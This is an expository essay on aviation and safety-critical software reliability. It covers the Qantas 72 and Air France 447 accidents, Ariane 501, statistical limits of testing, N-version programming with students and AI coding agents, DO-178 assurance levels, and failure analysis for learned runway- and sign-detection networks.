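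Two minutes later the nose dropped sharply. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the airplane did not respond for about two seconds. It reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet before the captain could return it to its previous altitude. A second, milder pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first.

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

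### How the spikes got through

Each of the three ADIRUs has its own angle-of-attack vane. For most measurements, the flight control computers took the middle of the three values. They could not safely do this for angle of attack because vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the nose. When the airplane flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong even if the left vane is correct. The computers therefore averaged the values from vanes 1 and 2 and used all three values as a check.

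The check ran 25 times a second:

- If vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both and used the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight.
- Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the new average once without checking it. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an airplane could safely use an old angle while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a fresh one.

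This dealt with a single spike, a steady drift or a permanent jump. It failed if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when the period ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator with this sequence:

| Time since the first spike began | Vane 1, as sent by its ADIRU | Vane 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
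| 0 s | False spike, lasting less than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, a second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the unchecked average |
| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The gradual fall in the last row came from a limit on how fast the angle could change. Airbus had included this limit to keep sudden jumps from affecting the controls, but here it prolonged the effect of the false value. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds after the unchecked reading, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the sidestick had no effect on pitch.

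A larger spike would have done less harm, because the computers drop to alternate law, which has no stall protection, if the angle of attack they are using goes above 30 degrees. The 26-degree value was high enough to trigger the protection but too low to disable it. Stall protection moved the elevators by four degrees, and a separate function that counters nose-up tendencies at high speed added six.

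The airplane eventually stepped down to a simpler law, but for the wrong reason. The two channels of each flight control computer read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the false angle made them calculate different elevator positions. Although the computers were not faulty, these disagreements made all three primary computers lose some or all of their functions. During the second pitch-down, no primary computer could still run normal law, so the system changed to alternate law. This removed stall protection and helped make that pitch-down milder, but the faulty ADIRU kept sending spikes.

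The crew also misunderstood which flight control functions remained. The sequence of computer faults had disabled automatic trim, which alternate law usually keeps, and left the airplane in a state between alternate and direct law that its designers had not planned to announce. The captain noticed that automatic trim had stopped, and the crew concluded that they were in direct law. They never got the message telling pilots to trim by hand, because it appeared only in direct law.

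### What the safety analysis missed

An ADIRU sends each measurement with a label that identifies it. The faulty unit's processor sometimes put the wrong label on a value, so it might send an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The investigators never found out why. They judged most possible triggers unlikely, including software errors and radio interference, but had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

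The manufacturer had estimated that the unit's built-in tests would detect 93.5 percent of all its failures, and 98.5 percent of those in the processor module. None of the tests checked whether the air data carried the right labels. One test sent a dummy value down the data lines and read it back, which showed only that the lines worked. Another checked that values were in range, but it ran before the labels went wrong. It would have passed 50.6 degrees anyway, because the valid range was −40 to 90 degrees. The tests did detect errors in the unit's inertial data, so the crew saw an inertial fault message. But the unit marked the false angles as valid, and the crew saw no air data fault message before the pitch-downs.

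The unit's FMEA, finished in 1992, did not include repeated spikes. Its "indeterminate output" category could have covered them, with an estimated undetected rate for angle of attack of 0.11 per million hours. That rate was no help in designing a filter, because the filter's effectiveness depended on the length and spacing of the spikes. The detection percentages were also limited, because they measured coverage only of the failures the analysts had listed.

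Airbus's assessment included the dangerous outcome, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. Airbus identified only one way this could happen, with two ADIRUs sending false angles at the same time, and calculated a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The flaw that allowed a single ADIRU to cause it came from a late correction. On a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand vanes had been temporarily wrong and the computers had rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second memory. It then repeated its tests, but did not test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

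The ATSB classed the result as hazardous rather than catastrophic, reasoning that the command was close to the largest possible and that the functions that produced it were limited or switched off near the ground. The maximum allowed rate for hazardous results is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A330s and the closely related A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with this one event, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the design met the target.

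That is weak evidence of the true rate, because one event in 28 million hours is statistically compatible with anything from about one in a billion to two in ten million per hour. The upper end of that range is above the ceiling. Airbus had also set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ for this condition, and at that rate the chance of seeing at least one event in 28 million hours would have been about 3 percent. The risk was also spread unevenly across the fleet. More than 8,000 ADIRUs of this model were in service, and the spikes occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation. Two of the three occasions involved the same unit, so passengers on the airplane carrying it faced a much higher risk than the fleet average.

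Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory. The new software also checks for an angle that keeps jumping, and rejects its source for the rest of the flight. The ATSB (2011) accepted that this solved the problem. The ADIRU's manufacturer tried adding a check on labels and values, but this slowed the unit's most frequent tasks, so the manufacturer made the existing test of the data lines stricter instead.

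### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the US National Transportation Safety Board's records. The site also lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

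According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue told the FAA that one of the airplane's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), ELAC 2, had caused the pitch-down and that the airline had replaced it. A notice from France's accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the pitch-down probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from another.

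If so, both upsets happened during a change between modes. On the Qantas flight, the false angle got through as the computers switched from a memorised value back to live data. Engineers usually test each mode of a system thoroughly, but changes between modes are harder to test because they last a fraction of a second and can happen with almost any combination of inputs. One of the ATSB's lessons for designers was to examine how different inputs affect each mode, "particularly during transitions between modes".

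On 28 November 2025 Airbus warned airlines that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without being commanded to and overload the airplane's structure. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA issued its own. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected ELAC before the next flight, though an airplane could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. An earlier software version was acceptable, which suggests that the weakness lay in how L104 handled corrupted data as well as in the chips.

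SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article by Belgian space-weather specialists, says about 6,000 aircraft were affected. Fewer than 100 were still grounded on 1 December. Airbus had tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all except a high-energy particle changing a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in the computer's memory. Such a change leaves no visible damage, so it is hard to confirm afterwards.

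Airbus pointed to intense solar radiation as the source of such particles. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely, because the Sun was not producing a burst of energetic protons that day. SIDC's explanation of the JetBlue event seems better. The difference matters for safety because airlines could delay flights during a forecast solar storm, but cosmic rays reach cruising altitude all the time, so the computer has to tolerate them. Solar storms can still raise the risk. One on 11 November 2025, after the JetBlue flight, raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level.

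In a preliminary report released on 29 January 2026, the US investigators described the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor. NTSB Reports still listed the investigation as ongoing in August 2026. Until the investigators publish a probable cause, the particle strike and the ELAC changeover remain likely explanations rather than findings.

### Pilots as the fallback

When automatic protection goes, the pilots take over its work. How well they can do so depends heavily on what they know about the failure. Three crews faced the same ADIRU fault:

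| Flight | Help available to the crew | When they switched off the unit's air data |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2006 | A fault light that came on intermittently | After 30 minutes |
| 7 October 2008 (Qantas 72) | No air data fault message or relevant procedure before the first pitch-down | Not before the pitch-downs |
| 27 December 2008 | A new procedure from Airbus | After 28 seconds |

The crews in 2006 and December 2008 did not experience a pitch-down. The Qantas 72 crew had two minutes before their first, and the ATSB concluded that most crews in their position would not have found the right switch in that time. Fault messages kept scrolling and the pilots could not silence the false alarms, but they still flew well. The captain compared the displays, stopped relying on the bad one and landed by hand.

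Air France flight 447 shows that even a correct and announced step down can end in a crash. On 1 June 2009 the A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers changed to alternate law. The captain was on a rest break, and one of the two co-pilots read aloud the message that protections had been lost.

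The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the airplane climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. Normal law would have prevented the stall. The measured speeds became valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall and mostly kept the nose up. The airplane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

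The pilots had enough working equipment to fly safely. When airspeed readings are unreliable, pilots can set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which together give a predictable speed. Inertial sensors measure the nose angle, and ice does not affect them. But the BEA's final report, published in 2012, found that the co-pilots had not been trained to use this procedure, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. The first messages also listed what the airplane had lost without identifying the cause, false airspeed readings.

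Alternate law also kept automatic trim, which made recovery harder. The trim followed the co-pilot's nose-up commands and moved the stabiliser from about 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. In direct law, the pilots would have had to turn the trim wheel themselves to move the stabiliser that far.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped while the airplane was still stalled. The warning depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, which need enough airflow to line up with. The computers therefore treated the angle as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which is sensible on a runway. In the stall, air met the pitot probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below 60 knots, although the airplane was moving much faster. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle became valid and the warning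 started again. Raising the nose, which was the wrong response, could stop the warning.

A warning that stayed on in flight until valid data showed the stall was over would have avoided this, but it would also have caused some false alarms. The BEA asked regulators to review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

Both A330 crews heard stall warnings while other instruments were giving false or conflicting information. The Qantas pilots were right to disbelieve theirs, but the Air France warnings were real. Always obeying the warning, or always ignoring it when other instruments disagreed, would have been wrong for one of the two crews. Showing the angle of attack from all three vanes could have helped both, since two vanes would have read normally on the Qantas flight and all three would have read high in the Air France stall. Like most airliners, the A330 did not show pilots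 this angle. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and that pilots practise manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude.

The two flights also support opposite views of how much authority automatic protection should have. Normal law would have kept Air France 447 from stalling, but on Qantas 72 it overrode a captain who was right. On Boeing's fly-by-wire 777, the controls become harder to move as the airplane approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. This makes it easier for pilots to override the protection when a sensor reading is false, but a confused pilot can also override it when the reading is correct.

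## Design errors, independence and the limits of testing

A design error in the A330's angle-of-attack filter injured people on Qantas flight 72. The error was present in every copy of the filter but harmless until particular inputs triggered it. Programs do not wear out, so all their faults are design errors, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

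Software failures can look random because nobody knows when the input that triggers a fault will next arrive. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that engineers therefore need probabilities for design faults as much as for component failures. But a program's failure rate depends on where it is used, so a program that works perfectly on one vehicle can fail on another.

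### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine received the command to ignite. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and motion. One was active, and the other ran alongside, ready to take over. Their hardware and software were identical, and the design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence:

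1. Software that aligned the units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it no longer served any purpose. On Ariane 4 this let controllers restart a late-interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it.
2. The software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the value grew too large.
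3. The conversion failed in the backup unit at 36.7 seconds, and the unit shut down its processor. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The units detected the error immediately and stopped. Stopping is sensible when a processor is broken and a healthy backup can take over, but here it switched off two healthy units. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures".

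Engineers had looked for this type of error. They found seven variables that might overflow in a conversion and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and because they believed that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the value that overflowed, this was true on Ariane 4. Nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. The full flight simulations also replaced the units with software, partly because the engineers considered the units already fully qualified. The board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the fault.

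One of its recommendations was that a sensor should never stop sending its best available data. Following this could have saved this flight, since the failed calculation no longer mattered, but it is riskier as a general rule. The faulty unit on Qantas flight 72 kept sending data and marked false angles as valid. A unit that has detected an error in itself needs to flag whatever it sends afterwards.

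### How long a test would have to run

If nobody can list a program's faults, an alternative is to run it under realistic conditions and count the failures. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for a system whose chance of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition, so a system that just meets the target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours.

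| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Each of these times would be a tenth as long at the FAA's ceiling. But a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate, so a useful test would take several times longer. All the world's commercial jets together would need 128 years to accumulate 10¹⁰ hours at the rate they flew in 2025.

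A test with no failures can also set an upper limit on the failure rate. If a program fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it survives n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance is about 5 percent when np is 3. After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for several targets, and the table below extends them to a target of 10⁻⁹.

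| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Time for one copy at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

If every commercial jet had run the same program throughout 2025 without a failure, those 78.3 million hours would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the program's failure rate was below about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a bound 38 times the ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

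These figures also assume that the tests contain the same mix of inputs as later use and that the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix be identical, because a single new input can trigger a fault. They describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Testing with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours the program ran without failure.

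Correcting faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one command and control system that Littlewood analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. Raising it to 1,054 seconds took almost twelve times as much testing. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures less often, so each is harder to find and matters less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Corrections can also introduce new faults. For a safety-critical program, Littlewood would therefore treat the corrected version as a new program and count only the failure-free time since the last correction.

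*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar limit by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of its surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, that gives an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 99 percent chance of surviving a ten-hour flight. To put the chance of failure on such a flight at 10⁻⁹, the person would need to see 10¹⁰ failure-free hours.

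An engineer who trusts the program's design can start from a stronger opinion of its reliability, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, the engineer wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must already have believed roughly the same thing before the test began.

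### Separately written versions

Several programs together might reach 10⁻⁹ even if no single program can be tested to that level. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. By the rule of three, testers could check that a version fails no more than once in a million runs by completing three million runs without a failure, which would take about five weeks.

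Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

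Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. But programs can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If two programs fail independently on any given hard input, both will fail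 on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 input in 10,000. Multiplying their average failure rates would give only 1 in a million.

The experiment drew strong criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that students had written small programs as a class project, with too little testing and no proper development discipline. They also pointed to an experiment of their own, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*:

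- Their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments that reported failure rates, although they conceded that one of those may have used deliberately difficult inputs.
- The critics had counted identical faults, but a vote goes wrong when failures coincide, and different faults can cause coincident failures. The critics had not tested for independence.
- A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities. It too found that failures were not independent.

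Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. The objection about size and students is fair, but they had already said that their result might not apply to other programs, and they never claimed that voting is useless. In their experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 600 times.

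*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students, using the original specification, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests.

| Result over a million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
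| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected with independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average, but voting reduced their failure rate by only a factor of about three. Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove the overlap in failures. One task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If two of the three voting programs share such a mistake, they outvote the correct one.

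Testing cannot establish that programs fail independently either. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour. If their failures were independent, a system of three voting programs would fail at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If coincident failures actually occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times that rate, a 100-year test would still have a 92 percent chance of observing none. So although an experiment can show that programs do not fail independently, it cannot show that they are independent enough to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

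### Rigour graded by harm

Civil aviation sets levels of development assurance for software, based on the severity of a failure, instead of a failure rate. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the industry's guidance on airborne software, took this approach after its drafting committee had looked at methods for estimating the probability of errors left after verification. According to Littlewood's quotation from the document, the committee concluded that none gave results trustworthy enough for this purpose. The current edition, DO-178C, keeps the approach, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* covers its use.

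| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | What the tests have to exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in a decision, shown to change the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with both results |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | The high-level requirements, with no measure of code coverage |

Software whose failure has no effect on safety is level E and falls outside the guidance. Developers at the higher levels must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and someone other than the person who did the work must check more of it.

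Suppose a program lowers the nose if the flaps are up and either the angle of attack is high or the airspeed is low. One test can exercise every statement, and two can produce both results. Level A requires at least four tests, to show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same. Testing every combination would take eight.

Such tests are good at finding code that does not meet its requirements, but much worse at finding requirements that are wrong or missing. Testers could have run every statement of Ariane 5's alignment software with values from an Ariane 4 flight and found nothing wrong.

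Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary, but finds no evidence that it is sufficient for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and there was no prior opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

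### Proof and diversity

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that no tester thought of. Engineers can prove, for example, that a number always fits in its register. The FAA's *AC 00-69*, a circular on good software practice, suggests that such formal methods may better detect errors that occur while a program runs. It also suggests building in protection at run time, since analysis alone may not be enough.

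Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that no real application was yet small enough and well enough understood for a proof to give practically complete assurance. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, and researchers have proved that whole operating-system kernels match their specifications. But the other difficulty they raised remains, because a proof still applies to a description of the program and its surroundings. If an engineer had assumed Ariane 4's range of velocities, a proof that the conversion could not overflow would have been valid but useless for Ariane 5. Without that assumption, the proof would have failed at the faulty line of code.

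Engineers also continue to use separately written programs, but without multiplying the programs' failure rates. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on, and neither can detect an error that the two programs share.

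ARP4754, aviation's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows diverse parts to be developed less rigorously. If two independently developed parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, each can meet the requirements of level B instead of the level A required of a single part. Developers don't have to state how often the two parts will fail together.

### Claims that evidence can support

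Littlewood and Strigini object to exempting software from numerical targets when every other part of a system has them. They leave open whether programs can reach 10⁻⁹, but argue that nobody can demonstrate it before the programs enter service. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as long failure-free tests and a good development record, justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but not several orders of magnitude more.

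They also explain why safety margins, a common engineering remedy, do little for software. A beam that holds twenty tonnes will hold ten, so a test at a high load is evidence about lower loads. Software has no such continuity, so a program may handle 32,767 and 40,000 correctly and fail on a value between them.

Reliability is easier to test in a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that experts judged the evidence good enough for only one failure in 1,000. A review of the plant's overall safety case found this sufficient. After the station was licensed, engineers ran a statistical test large enough to support the original figure, which takes about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99 percent confidence.

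Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should estimate software reliability wherever they can, because omitting it can distort the rest of the analysis. Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the example of a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give the program an absurdly low rate such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C. Even an estimate within a factor of ten would help engineers direct their effort to the right place.

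Computers have also made large tests practical. Ashmore's team ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core when testing a control algorithm already in use. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run the 4.61 million tests needed to show, with 99 percent confidence, a failure probability below one in a million in under eight minutes. In less than four hours, it could try all 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. But adding one 16-bit input would increase that time to 27 years, and a program whose output also depends on earlier inputs has far more cases to test. Testers also need an automatic way to check whether each answer is right.

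Ashmore concedes that the method is hard to apply to software that runs continuously and responds in real time, where the requirement is a failure rate per hour. Showing a rate below one in a million per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing instead of 4.61 million tests, which is 526 years with a single copy of the software. The limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner's flight controls is a thousand times stricter.

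## Why a learned model's errors escape failure-mode analysis

No practical test can show that a learned model or ordinary software fails less than once in a billion hours. But engineers can check ordinary code line by line against written requirements. A neural network that finds the runway has no lines that correspond to requirements, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

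The argument that failure-mode analysis cannot bound such a network's errors goes like this:

1. Failure-mode analysis bounds risk by giving each part a known function, a list of ways to fail and a rate for each.
2. The network's parts are its weights, and nobody gave any weight a function of its own.
3. Nobody can list the inputs that cause errors, because engineers specify the task with examples.
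4. The error rate depends on the conditions of use, and those change.
5. Failure-mode analysis therefore puts no bound on how often the network will be wrong.

The argument is about a network that runs as designed. A broken processor can also corrupt the output, but that is a hardware failure with an ordinary failure rate.

### Weights have no separate jobs

An angle-of-attack vane has one function, so an engineer can work out what happens if it sticks. In a runway network with ten million weights, a small change to one weight might make the output slightly worse for some runways and slightly better for others. Researchers have found units inside networks that respond to recognisable things such as edges or wheels, but nobody has fully divided a large network into parts with known functions.

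This also weakens the code-coverage tests that critical airborne software has to pass. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so processing one picture runs nearly all of its code. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network finds runways.

Engineers can still list failures of a learned model's function as a whole, as they do for a microchip, even though the model lacks internal functions.

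### An FMEA of the outputs

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies this approach to a pedestrian detector. It starts from missed pedestrians and false detections, and connects each to weaknesses in the model, their causes and possible countermeasures. A similar table for the runway network might look like this:

| Output failure | Effect on the aircraft | What could reveal it |
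|---|---|---|
| Misses a runway that is in view | Has to climb away and try again | A map and the aircraft's position show that a runway should be there |
| Reports a runway where there is only a field | May descend towards the field | The same map |
| Labels a taxiway as a runway | May land on the taxiway | The map, if the position is accurate enough to separate the two |
| Finds the runway but places it 30 metres to one side | May land beside it | A second position source, or a jump between successive images |

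The list is short because an output can be wrong in only a few ways. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) suggests adding a generic "unknown failure mode" to cover anything else. This makes the list complete by definition, but an engineer cannot estimate a rate for an unknown mode or design a specific check for it.

An error's effect depends on when it happens. *The missing link* (2021), on automated driving, notes that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing a distant one may be harmless. It therefore groups errors into patterns, such as missing an object within 20 metres. Similarly, failing to detect a runway from ten kilometres away does little harm if the network detects it at five.

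An FMEA of outputs can therefore do a large part of its job, which is to rank errors by harm and identify where the aircraft needs a second source of information. But the network's table lacks the column of failure rates that the vane's table had.

### A task specified by examples

The National Academies describe a learned component's specification as a set of training examples. The set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. Engineers have to assume that an input between two examples will produce an output between those two examples' outputs, but some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way.

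A model can also learn the wrong features from its training examples. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A runway-detection network might similarly rely on grass beside the runway and miss a runway in a desert. An engineer filling in an FMEA would have no reason to write "fails without grass", because grass is not part of the task description.

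Learned models are especially weak on rare cases because training usually reduces the average error. If one training picture in a thousand shows a snow-covered runway, getting all of those pictures wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions "discount rare events".

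Many of these systems also work in what the study calls open worlds, where they will encounter new kinds of objects even within their operational domain. The study recommends that developers keep collecting such cases and retraining. But retraining changes the weights, so evidence from the old version may not apply to the new one. The approach also assumes that the training data contain every important kind of variation, which the National Academies say nobody can check before deployment.

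The study illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The best network it cites was right 97.0 percent of the time, while a safety-critical system might need an error rate of 10⁻⁹. George Pappas, who chaired the study, calls this "a critical gap" in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*. The gap is real, but the ImageNet figure measures errors per photograph, while the 10⁻⁹ figure measures dangerous failures of a whole system. A landing aircraft takes many pictures of the same runway, so misreading one need not cause an accident.

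### From missed images to missed signs

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a failure target for a neural network from the failure rate allowed for the whole system. It is the best reply to the claim that failure-mode analysis gives no rate. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition. A fault tree divides the allowed failure rate among the system's parts, which gives the network a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for failing to confirm a sign.

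The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

P = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is comfortably below the target. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than one image in ten.

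The weak point is the assumption that the network's errors are independent. The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so whatever makes the network miss the sign in one image is likely to make it miss the sign in the next.

| Assumption about the misses | Chance of failing to confirm a sign |
|---|---|
| 10% of images, independently | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% of images, independently (in rain, say) | 4 × 10⁻³ |
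| 10% independently, plus one sign in 1,000 that the network never detects | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10% on average, but always all 12 images or none | 0.1 |

Only the first row meets the target. The formula can also give implausibly low failure probabilities. If the network missed the sign in 2 percent of images, and the misses were independent, the calculated chance of failing to confirm a sign would be below one in a billion.

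Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says the formula only sets the requirements. Engineers must then verify them with realistic sequences of images. That answer works if they test the target for whole signs directly, because a network could meet the limit of one missed image in ten and still miss far too many signs.

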